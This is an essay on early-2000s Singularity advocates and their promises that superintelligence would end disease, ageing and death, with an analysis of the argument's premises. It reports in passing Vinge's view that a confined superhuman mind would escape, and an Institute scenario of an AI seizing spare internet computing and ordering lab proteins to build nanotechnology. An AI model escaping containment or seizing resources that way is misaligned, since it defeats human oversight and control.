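# Immortality and the End of Disease as Reasons to Seek the Singularity

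## The Singularity and transhumanism around the year 2000

The technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change many people expect to follow. Around 2000, a loose network of programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed this event, mostly on email lists and at small conferences, and some of them wanted to help bring it about. A common reason was that minds much better than ours could end ageing, cure every disease, and eliminate hunger and war. Many of them called themselves transhumanists, meaning they thought people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death from ageing.

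The Singularity and transhumanism are logically separate ideas, though they are easy to confuse because the same people often held both. "Singularity" also has at least three meanings, and the differences matter a good deal to anyone who wants to promise a cure.

### Three meanings of one word

In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept speeding up and seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the term. His essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, quoted Ulam but defined the singularity more narrowly. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence.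 He wrote that it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

By 2007 people were using the word "Singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, sorted the uses into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He published this classification on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

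Accelerating change is the sense that the inventor Ray Kurzweil used. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Technology, on his account, grows exponentially, and the rate of progress itself doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The sum is roughly right if one grants the doubling:

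$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\,(2^{10}-1) \approx 14{,}800 \text{ years.}$$

But the result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the same century would hold about 900 years of progress. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure "a year of progress".

Vinge himself used "Singularity" to mean an event horizon, a point beyond which we cannot see the future. He thought science-fiction writers were the first to run into it, when they tried to extrapolate honestly and found "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did, so to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that smart. In its strong form, this argument makes the future after the Singularity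 absolutely unpredictable, which would make a promise that it will end cancer as groundless as a prophecy that it will kill everyone. The chess example doesn't support so strong a claim. A spectator who cannot guess a single one of Deep Blue's moves can still bet sensibly that it will win if he knows that its engineers built it to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made a related point in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which separates the claim that change will be abrupt from the claim that nobody can predict its results, and the second claim needs its own argument.

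The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965 in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better one could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it by the end of the twentieth century.

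Apart from the date, the weak point in Good's argument is the step from "better" to "explosion". Yudkowsky's version states the missing condition, which is that each improvement in intelligence has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is $k$, one initial improvement leads to $1 + k + k^2 + \dots$ improvements in all. If $k$ is 0.9, the total is ten and the process stops. If $k$ is above one, the total keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Good gave a reason to think that improvements lead to further improvements, but none to think that the later ones stay as large, and so none to put $k$ above one. The question is still open, though people now split it into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback loops that run through AI software, chip technology and chip production, with the shortest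 delays in software and the longest in building new chip factories.

Yudkowsky noted that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Someone who extends today's curve for computing power to 2099, past the point where machines outthink people, assumes that those machines will not change the pace, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. He also assumes that he can predict what happens after that point, which contradicts the event horizon. Vinge's essay contains all three ideas, since progress accelerates before the Singularity, runs away during it and becomes unpredictable after it. Bostrom's FAQ is closest to Good, because it describes a progress curve that becomes nearly vertical, most likely because some intelligence has begun to enhance itself. A promise to cure disease can rest on Kurzweil's sense of the Singularity or on Good's,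 but not on the strict form of the event horizon.

### Longer lives without a Singularity, and the reverse

Bostrom's FAQ also formally defines transhumanism as a movement whose members think that "fundamentally improving the human condition" through reason is possible and desirable, above all with technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. A second clause adds the study of what such technologies may bring, including their dangers. The definition includes the end of ageing but not artificial intelligence, a date or a sudden break in history.

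In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that transhumanism does not depend on the most radical technologies being feasible, such as superintelligence (a mind far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field). Someone who expects none of these technologies can still support anti-ageing medicine, genetic engineering or drugs that improve memory. Some transhumanists thought the Singularity was likely, while others expected that progress in AI would never cause very sudden change.

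The hope for a much longer life also had its own history. In 1962, three years before Good's paper, Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality*. The book launched cryonics, the practice of storing the legally dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Ettinger reasoned that medicine keeps advancing and that chemical activity stops when a body is cold enough, so a frozen patient can be kept until treatment is possible. His argument did not depend on a superhuman machine.

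Vinge, by contrast, expected greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years but did not present it as a way to cure disease. He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, since the new minds might keep something like human minds as components for dull work. He thought nobody could prevent these developments, because every advance in automation brings such military, economic and even artistic advantages that a ban only lets someone else get there first. He also doubted that confinement would work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would, over years of its own time, find a way out. People could still, in his view, set the initial conditions a little better. He wrote that, despite his technological optimism, he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

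One passage in the essay does sound like the later promises. Vinge wrote that if our most extravagant hopes came true, immortality would be achievable, "or at least a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". He then treated immortality as a problem. He argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. To go on living it must grow, and once it has grown enough, it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be. Vinge named no disease that the Singularity would cure. The medicine he mentioned, artificial limbs and a slow brain link for stroke patients, was already being researched or looked feasible at the time.

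So someone who expects superhuman intelligence needs a further argument to conclude that it will end ageing, and someone who wants to end ageing needs one to conclude that building such an intelligence is the way to do it.

### The people and their organisations

The Extropians were the first of these groups to organize modern transhumanists. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. More, a British immigrant to California, had changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. He wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and, in the early and more libertarian years, "spontaneous order". The Extropians' email list, started in 1991 according to *The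 Politics of Transhumanism*, probably had the most influence. Bostrom recalls that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The quality of the postings varied, but he thought the best were far ahead of anything in print.

Bostrom wanted something more respectable, and in early 1998 he founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association was open to people of any politics, and by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The *Timeline of transhumanism* gives its present name as Humanity+.

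The Foresight Institute is older than both. Eric Drexler, the main theorist of molecular nanotechnology, founded it in 1986 with Christine Peterson, then his wife. They wanted to prepare the world for that technology and work towards its safe use.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in 2000 and grew up around Yudkowsky's work. In a notice on Foresight's news site, Yudkowsky announced that the institute had obtained tax-exempt status and that it meant "to directly implement the Singularity". It planned to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass human beings. It was also studying what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are benevolent and stay benevolent.

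Kurzweil reached by far the largest audience. He was a successful inventor before he wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he later published a health guide, with the doctor Terry Grossman, on how to live long enough to live forever. He and Yudkowsky even defined "singularitarian" differently. Yudkowsky defined it in 2000 as someone who thinks the Singularity is desirable and works to bring it about, while Kurzweil required only that a person understand the Singularity and have reflected on what it means for their own life.

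These circles overlapped heavily. Foresight listed both Yudkowsky and Kurzweil among its senior associates, and a special interest group on the Singularity met at one of its gatherings. Not all attendees shared their views. When Kurzweil told a Foresight conference that people would merge with machines and become resistant to disease, a graduate student in the audience called it "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history", and many of the other listeners giggled.

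### Molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading

When members of this network explained how disease or death would end, they often pointed to one of two technologies, and neither existed.

Molecular nanotechnology, which Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), is a proposed way of building things to atomic specification. It would use assemblers, machines too small to see, whose computer-controlled arms would hold reactive molecules in position so that each bonds at a chosen place. Ribosomes in living cells already build proteins from amino acids by following genetic instructions, and an assembler would do the same for almost any chemically stable structure. Proponents hoped for abundance because assemblers could also copy themselves, so their products might cost about as much as firewood or potatoes. Healthy tissue and a tumour differ in how their atoms are arranged, so proponents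 also hoped that machines small enough to enter a cell could repair most kinds of damage. Such machines would still need instructions. Bostrom's FAQ says that once the first full assembler exists, progress will go as fast as people can produce designs, perhaps with the help of engineering AI. Superintelligence was supposed to supply those designs. The possibility of assemblers was itself in dispute. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological ones are impossible. Bostrom, an advocate, replied in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. In 2003, enthusiasts commonly guessed that the first assembler would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade.

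Mind uploading means transferring a human mind from a brain to a computer. First, someone scans a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and the strength of the connections between them, perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices with electron microscopes, or by taking it apart with nanomachines. They then reconstruct the network from the scan, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run it on a very fast computer. Bostrom gives one estimate of the speed required, multiplying $10^{11}$ neurons by $10^3$ connections each, 100 signals per second and 10 instructions per signal to get $10^{17}$ instructions per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a thousandth of that would be enough. An upload would not age, and with regular back-up copies it might last as long as the universe. Uploading would not cure the body's diseases, but it would leave the body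 behind. It counts as survival only if the upload is the same person, which Bostrom says many philosophers accept under at least some conditions, for instance if memories and values carry over and earlier states of the mind help cause the later ones. Copying is a problem for that view, because two uploads of one brain would meet both conditions equally well, and they cannot both be the one person who was scanned. If an upload is not the same person, a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient, and only a long-lived replica remains.

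## What advocates promised, and the argument behind it

Advocates of the Singularity made their promises between 1999 and 2009 in emails, web pages, a newsletter and magazine articles. Kurzweil predicted outright that illness would end. Yudkowsky hoped for much more, including endless life, but warned that it might never happen. The Singularity Institute promised its donors only that hard problems would become easier.

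### 150,000 deaths a day

In January 2001 a member of an email list complained that Yudkowsky did not care what became of humanity, so long as it survived long enough to create a superintelligence. Another member defended him. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re* with three beliefs he said he had held since the day he first heard the word "Singularity". One was that "one of the primary moral drivers" behind it was to stop 150,000 deaths a day worldwide. The others were that humanity and the Singularity had no conflict of interest, and that people should drop any part of human nature that turned out to be a bad idea.

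He gave no source for the figure, but it is about right. It comes to roughly 55 million deaths a year. Around 2000, the world had about six billion people and nearly nine in every thousand died each year, which gives almost the same total. But the figure covers deaths from every cause, including car crashes, murders and malaria in small children as well as old age. A cure for ageing would have prevented only some of them. To prevent them all, a superintelligence would also have to stop accidents and violence, or keep back-up copies of people.

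### From ending hunger to endless life

Yudkowsky (2000) used the same figure in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto, revised in April 2001, for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Singularitarians did not have to agree on what the Singularity would bring. One might expect "enormously accelerated economic progress" that eliminates poverty and hunger. Another might expect the whole planet to become tiny computers, with every human uploaded into a private paradise, and a third might refuse to predict anything beyond the event horizon. Yudkowsky thought they should all divide their efforts in about the same way. That is doubtful for someone who expects only faster growth, because vaccination, schooling and trade also reduce poverty and don't require inventing a new kind of mind.

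His own greatest hope was what he called Apotheosis, in which every human being keeps growing in mind and personality and has "life without bound, without end". He had already posted most of that passage to an email list in September 1999, in *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999), as an answer to the question "What do I want?" He set it beside lines from a comic song he had written, in which nanotechnology brings longevity, prosperity and a brewery, creates paradise, and then turns it into goo.

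In the *Principles* he admitted that Apotheosis might be unattainable. He thought the most common reason people gave for this was that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and would break people up for "spare atoms". A few paragraphs later he listed the evils he was working to stop, permanently and without exception, including child abuse, illiteracy, old age, poverty, torture, tyranny and death. He added: "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." He was certain about the goal but openly unsure of reaching it, so the list alone makes him sound far more confident than he was.

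### What the Institute told the public

In 2002 the Singularity Institute published a web page called "Why Work Toward the Singularity." *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, reprinted a long passage from it. The Institute began by saying it could not speak for everyone who cared about the Singularity, or even for its own donors. It then tried to explain how anyone could predict what a mind smarter than ours would do for us.

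The Institute's answer was to look for a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Nobody can set an upper bound, since any limit we propose might have a simple workaround that we are not clever enough to see. Asking for a full list of its achievements would be like asking Benjamin Franklin to predict computers from his experiments with electricity. But if people can already see how more or faster human thinking would solve a problem, a smarter-than-human mind can probably solve it too, perhaps by a quite different method. The Institute wrote that we can say of any such problem, "This is part of what's at stake in the Singularity."

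This inference is reasonable, and it avoids the event-horizon objection because it doesn't require predicting how the superintelligence will solve a problem. But it covers only problems that more thinking would be enough to solve. It probably holds for a hard proof or an engineering design. Whether it holds for cancer depends on how much of the remaining difficulty lies in thinking and how much in slow experiments on living tissue, and the inference cannot settle that.

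The Institute also imagined how quickly an AI might develop nanotechnology. The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, quotes the scenario to attack it. An AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours, then needs a few more hours to work out how to design proteins that fold as it wants. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves in solution into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

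The site also said that hastening the Singularity could save lives. In *Altruist Support*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, a would-be donor named Giles quoted the Institute as saying that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Another user quoted the next part, which said that a well-supported effort might bring the transition a few years earlier, "saving millions of people who would have otherwise died". At 55 million deaths a year, bringing the Singularity forward by three years would save about 165 million people if all deaths stopped on the day it arrived. "Millions" is therefore a cautious number. By the time Giles complained, the Institute had come to care more about how safely the Singularity arrived than how soon, and it told him that the sentence about accelerating was out of date.

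The Institute was more careful when it asked for money, predicting progress against disease but not cures. In May 2004, its new executive director sent supporters its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). In a standing description at the end, the Institute explained that a safe Singularity would make the problems of preventing and treating Alzheimer's disease and AIDS "much easier to solve", because intelligence determines how well people solve problems. It added that a great improvement in intelligence would make every humanitarian problem "more amenable to solution".

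### Kurzweil and Mijic

In *Reinventing humanity*, an article for the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) used the word "will" almost throughout. "Illness, as we know it, will be eradicated," he wrote. World hunger and poverty "will be solved", pollution will vanish, and we "will be able to live as long as we choose". Billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, would destroy pathogens, correct errors in DNA and remove toxins, allowing people to live indefinitely without ageing. Later he wrote that real longevity will come only when we leave our biological bodies entirely and keep back-ups of ourselves as software. The two passages are hard to reconcile, unless he meant that nanobots would stop ageing but people without a back-up could still die in accidents.

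Kurzweil also cited an estimate by Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of nanotechnology, that preventing 90% of naturally occurring medical problems would let people live for more than a thousand years. The print edition, which Tucker introduced in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, has 99% in the same sentence. Preventing 90% would leave ten times as many medical problems as preventing 99%, but both versions give the same lifespan, which suggests that nobody relied heavily on the percentage.

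Kurzweil expected warfare to continue, and wrote that it "will move toward nanobot-based weapons, as well as cyber-weapons". He said he expected the constructive uses of the new technologies to keep outweighing the destructive ones, but he called for much more investment in defences.

In late 2009 Michael Anissimov, who had become the Institute's advocacy director in 2004, and Roko Mijic, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, wrote a miniseries on the Singularity for the magazine *GOOD*. Mijic wrote the instalment about what smarter minds might do. He argued that smarter beings "could solve many of the problems" that people find hard, including involuntary death, disease and ageing, poverty, war and environmental damage. He conceded that such an intelligence "might not be able to solve all of them", but bet that it would do a much better job than we do. He ended the paragraph with a stronger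 claim, that a series of self-improving intelligences could probably cure all human diseases and colonize the galaxy at close to the speed of light.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky, 2000–2001 | Emerson, for the Institute, 2004 | Kurzweil, 2006 | Anissimov and Mijic, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Hope of endless life, which may be unattainable | No mention | People "will" live as long as they choose | Smarter minds "could" end involuntary death, with no guarantee |
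| Cancer and other disease | A goal, with no forecast | Alzheimer's and AIDS "much easier to solve" | Illness "will be eradicated" | "Could probably cure all human diseases" |
| Hunger and poverty | Growth alone might end both | No separate mention, but every humanitarian problem becomes easier | Both "will be solved" | Smarter minds "could" end poverty, with no mention of hunger |
| War | Hope of preventing one final war | No separate mention, but every humanitarian problem becomes easier | Continues with new weapons | Smarter minds "could" end war, with no guarantee |

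These writers were most confident about disease and least confident about war. Oddly, they seldom promised a cure for cancer by name. Yudkowsky included a cancer patient among the people he could look in the eye because he was working to help them. Kurzweil described a proposal to heat gold particles inside tumours, but as an example of nanotechnology that researchers were already working on. A cure for cancer was still the standard example of a benefit. UT Austin's *The Singularity*, a class exercise, sent students to the Institute's website and asked them for one likely, very high-impact benefit of the Singularity other than "a cure for cancer".

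### Motives, forecasts and appeals

Someone who says that the Singularity will end death may be explaining why they work for it, predicting what will happen, or persuading other people to give money and time. They can do all three at once, but the evidence for each is different. A person's letters and habits are good evidence of their motives, but not of whether a machine can stop ageing.

In his 1999 email, Yudkowsky wrote about what he hoped the ultimate good would turn out to be, but gave no date, probability or mechanism. His motive in the *Principles* is more personal, because all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis.

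Kurzweil also had a personal motive. His co-author, the doctor Terry Grossman, wrote a sidebar in the same issue of *The Futurist* titled "Ray Kurzweil's Plan for Cheating Death". According to Grossman, Kurzweil took more than 200 supplement pills a day and had for years recorded everything he ate, down to the grams in each serving. Tests at Grossman's own clinic put Kurzweil's biological age almost two decades below his real one. The sidebar's subheading is more cautious than the article, with a cure for ageing that only "may" come within fifty years.

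Others made forecasts without promising anyone anything, as Vinge did in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The Singularity Institute also predicted smarter-than-human intelligence, "in the next few years or decades", in a description of itself copied in 2004 by Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. It called itself "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", but did not say in that passage what anyone would gain.

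The bulletin of May 2004, by contrast, was mainly an appeal. The Institute wanted donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, and it was looking for programmers with a background in cognitive science. The largest gift in March and April had been $7,000, and several people gave $10 a month. Alzheimer's and AIDS appear only in the closing description of the charity, a few lines before the Institute offers readers a "rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". The update on the AI project mentions no disease. By December 2010 the Institute's language was more economic. The *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a matching-gift campaign announced by Anissimov, asked whether readers wanted to maximize "the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent".

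Yudkowsky's emails are evidence that the promises were not just a way to raise money. He wrote about the death toll to people on a discussion list, in answer to an accusation of coldness, and did not ask them for anything. He also told them which of his views had changed, including two that made the Singularity look less simple than he had once believed. The promise is still useful for persuading people, however. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), the cancer cure is now among the most common arguments made by executives whose companies are racing to develop superintelligent AI.

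### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had another reason to want a superintelligence, one that did not depend on immortality. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, because armies would use it to fight a war that could sterilize the Earth. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He planned to build a self-improving seed AI, but thought a private effort would probably be too slow, so he wanted a whole industry to grow up around AI software that anyone could use and improve. His target year of 2010 was a deadline for outracing nanotechnology rather than the date he presented as most likely.

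In the *Principles* he explained this reasoning in more detail, calling it "the survivalist reason to be a Singularitarian". Sooner or later, he argued, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. Banning nanotechnology would not help, because rogue states or terrorists would develop it in secret. A superintelligence is the better choice because intelligence, unlike a weapon, "can have conscience". The first transhuman mind would be powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe.

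But a superintelligence would presumably invent nanotechnology itself, and in the scenario that Kelly quoted, it does so within days. Winning the race would therefore give the AI control of the dangerous machines, and people would be safer only if it used them well. Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to come a few years before human-level AI. Yudkowsky had written his plan to prevent that order, yet both men thought the machines would be enormously powerful.

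*The Plan to Singularity* does not by itself do much to weaken the claim that the hope of immortality drove the movement. Yudkowsky hardly mentions medicine there, but he says at the start that he assumes his readers already know why a Singularity is desirable, so we can infer little from the omission. His plan for winning supporters is not about medicine either. He wanted rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who would work without pay, and as little attention from politicians and television as possible. He thought the "coolness factor" might attract enough programmers, since every true hacker "wants to code an AI and save the world", but he did not intend to rely on it. He expected companies to join in because AI tools would make their software cheaper to develop.

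The *Principles* are better evidence, because there he gave several motives side by side, and living forever was not the only one. He argued that delay would leave humanity facing the same choice and would condemn many living people to die of old age. Elsewhere he went much further, writing that even if we knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal that everyone could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. His "ultimate reason" for being a Singularitarian was that there must be at least one argument, as deep as any he knew, that people had not yet discovered and a greater mind could find.

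Immortality was one of several motives for Yudkowsky, and he probably would have sought the Singularity without it. Kurzweil's interest in the Singularity is much harder to separate from his wish to live long enough to see it. There is less evidence about the other members. The Institute guessed that many of its supporters shared "a sense of being present at a critical moment in history", which people could feel without expecting to live longer than their parents.

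### The argument in four premises

None of these writers set out the whole argument in steps, but one can reconstruct it from what they wrote:

1. **Value:** involuntary death, disease, hunger and war are great evils that ought to be ended.
2. **Tractability:** sufficient intelligence can solve these problems quickly.
3. **Timing:** people can create such intelligence soon, within the lives of people now living.
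4. **Direction:** the intelligence will serve these ends, either because people use it for them or because it pursues them itself.

The conclusion is that working for the Singularity is the best way to help.

These writers argued least for the value premise. Yudkowsky stated it most forcefully, in his death toll and his list of evils. Kurzweil reminded readers how short, poor and disease-ridden most lives were two centuries ago, and that many people still live this way. Mijic and the Institute called death and disease problems and assumed readers would agree. Calling death from old age a problem is more controversial than calling hunger one, though the word "involuntary" in Mijic's list makes the claim somewhat less so, because it leaves out people who are ready to die.

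All of them stated the tractability premise, but for different reasons. The Institute argued from lower bounds. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth in technology, with AI as one of three revolutions, so he could expect great medical progress even before machines outthink people. Mijic argued from history that humans took control of the planet in a few tens of thousands of years because they were smarter than other animals, so a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees should be able to do things that seem unreasonable to us. Yudkowsky mostly asserted the premise, writing that there were "ultratechnologies" that could crush human stupidity "like an eggshell".

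The timing premise makes the argument urgent for people now alive. If superintelligence is two hundred years away, it might still be the best hope for their descendants, but it would come too late for them. Kurzweil gave dates, and in early 2001 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in 2008. Mijic said only that researchers "may" find out how to build such a mind in the twenty-first century, possibly after all of *GOOD*'s readers have died. Under its later name, MIRI, the Institute dropped this premise. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that MIRI does not forecast any particular time for the arrival of such AI.

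The direction premise changed the most. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, in which case nobody would have to do anything about an AI's goals. By January 2001 he had changed his mind and thought that a friendly superintelligence might take additional effort. That June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something that engineers have to design. In the 2004 bulletin, the Institute promised not to start any project that might endanger humanity until it had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

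Kurzweil relied on the direction premise more than he defended it. He wrote that "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled", but he argued that people would merge with the machines and that an intelligence derived from human civilization should still count as human. Counting as human would not guarantee that it behaved well, since humans fight wars.

Mijic made the premise conditional by describing what an intelligence could do "if" someone put it to the task of solving human problems. In the same article, he noted that the rise of human intelligence had been fatal for many other species. If the gap he cited between people and chimpanzees is a reason to think that a superintelligence could cure every disease, it is equally a reason to think that it could do to us what we have done to other animals. Yudkowsky later rejected the direction premise for AI built with present methods.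 *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the dice for superhuman AI as "dramatically loaded against us".

The premises about tractability, timing and direction are all factual, and all three must be true for the benefit to arrive. The probability of that is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier ones hold:

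$$P(\text{benefit}) = P(\text{tractability}) \times P(\text{timing}) \times P(\text{direction}).$$

Someone who gives each of the three premises an 80% chance of being true should put the probability of the benefit at about 51%. At 50% each, the probability is one in eight. Even then the expected benefit is large, because one eighth of 55 million deaths a year is almost seven million. This is why Yudkowsky could write that Apotheosis was not a promise and still devote his life to it. But the calculation works only if little is lost when a premise fails. If the tractability or timing premise is false, the loss is mostly wasted effort, whereas everyone could die if the direction premise is false.

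Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish that working for the Singularity is the best way to help. That conclusion also requires that one more person's work or money makes a real difference to the outcome, and that the same effort would do less good elsewhere. The Institute argued for the first claim. In the 2004 bulletin, it estimated that a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI than to advance electronic links to the brain, and that AI would probably come sooner anyway. This compares two routes to the Singularity and gives no reason to prefer either to a malaria programme or a cancer laboratory. Mijic compared smarter-than-human intelligence with spaceflight and cleaner energy, which he thought deserved less attention.

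Kurzweil came closest to a general comparison when he wrote that "only technology" has the scale to confront poverty and disease, but vaccines and fertilizer are technology too. He concluded that too many restrictions on research would be "ethically unjustified", given the chance to relieve disease and poverty, and he accepted narrow limits on particular dangers, such as publishing the genome of the 1918 flu. This is more modest than the Singularitarian conclusion, because a reader could agree with it without funding work on superintelligence.

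## Living indefinitely: life extension and longevity escape velocity

Advocates of the Singularity gave more numbers and dates for an end to death from ageing than for any other benefit they expected, so that prediction is the easiest to check. It is also easy to misread, because people use "living longer" to mean several quite different things.

### From healthspan to immortality

Healthspan is the number of years a person spends in good health. Life expectancy is an average, and demographers calculate it in two ways. Period life expectancy, the figure in most news reports, is how long people would live on average if one year's death rates at every age never changed. Cohort life expectancy is the actual average for everyone born in a given year, so for people now alive it has to be a forecast. Maximum lifespan is the longest anyone has lived. According to ZME Science, the verified record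 is held by Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days.

These measures can change independently. Preventing infant deaths greatly raises life expectancy but doesn't change maximum lifespan, and a drug that kept people healthy until they died, without delaying death, would raise only healthspan. The biologist William Mair explained in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that average life expectancy rose in several long-lived countries between 1990 and 2019, while maximum lifespan did not change.

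Most advocates used "radical life extension" to mean extending human life far past Calment's record, and "immortality" to mean an indefinite lifespan, or life without death from ageing. People who did not age would still die of other causes. *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004), a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer life, compares them to radioactive atoms with a half-life. If the half-life is 500 years, someone who has already lived for 1,000 years has an even chance of living another 500, the same chance he had at the start. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) notes that Kurzweil also expects accidents, violence and infections to go on killing people.

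True immortality is much harder. With a constant yearly risk of death $m$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is about $e^{-mt}$, which shrinks towards zero however small $m$ is. A person has a real chance of never dying only if the risk keeps falling. If it started at 0.05% a year and halved every century, the chance of living forever would be about 93%. No medical treatment would keep lowering the risk like this, though Kurzweil hoped that back-up copies of the mind might.

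### Three bridges

In their health guide *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), Kurzweil and Grossman set out a plan for reaching an indefinite lifespan by crossing three "bridges". The first is what a person can do now through diet, exercise, medical tests and a great many supplements. It should keep the reader alive until the second, biotechnology, when doctors can switch off harmful genes, add useful ones and grow rejuvenated tissue. That should keep the reader alive until the third, nanotechnology combined with AI, when tiny machines repair the body from inside.

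In 2006 Kurzweil expected society to feel the full effects of the biotechnology revolution by 2020. He thought nanotechnology was about a decade behind biotechnology and would have obvious and widespread effects by the mid to late 2020s. In 2009 he and Grossman published a second guide. Publishers Weekly's review, *Transcend* (2009), described the reader's immediate goal as living through "the next 20 or so years".

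If these dates are right, staying alive is worth far more than usual. Someone who dies of a preventable heart attack in 2028 loses perhaps ten years of ordinary life, and may also lose the centuries that would have followed. Even a mediocre regimen could be worth the trouble. Suppose that 60% of men aged 60 live to 80. A man who halves his risk of dying in each of those years raises his chance to $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 77%. This improves his chance of an indefinite life by 17 percentage points if the third bridge is ready when he turns 80, but if it comes fifty years late, he has spent a lot on vitamins and gained only a few extra years.

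Reviewers thought better of the health advice than of the science. Boothby, in *Fantastic voyage*, a review for *Chemistry World*, found the diet more sensible than most and its references extremely thorough. But one author took 88 pills a day and the other over 250. The chapter on methylation, a chemical change that helps to control genes, defined the word and then listed problems and the pills for them, without explaining how the problems arise. The second and third bridges disappointed Boothby most, and she called them "little more than a thin veneer of science over yet another diet book". A friendlier reviewer, in *Review of Ray Kurzweil and Terry Grossman, M.D.’s Voyage*, objected mainly to the cost. Water ionizers alone cost between $700 and $1,200, and if the later bridges are as expensive, only the very wealthy will be able to afford them.

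The first bridge also had a medical problem. Both guides recommended adjusting one's hormones, but *Adaptation, aging, and genomic information*, an evolutionary critique of anti-ageing medicine, argues that the most widely used supplements, growth hormone and sex steroids, probably shorten life because they push the body to devote more resources to reproduction and fewer to upkeep. Researchers on ageing had already warned in Scientific American that no product then on sale had been proven to slow ageing. The first bridge could still lower a reader's risk of heart disease or diabetes, as good diets do. That is much less than slowing ageing, but it is all the plan strictly needs if the other two bridges are ready in time.

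### Why curing diseases would not be enough

Among adults, the yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825, and it still holds well from about 30 to very old age. If $\mu(x)$ is the death rate at age $x$ and $A$ is a constant,

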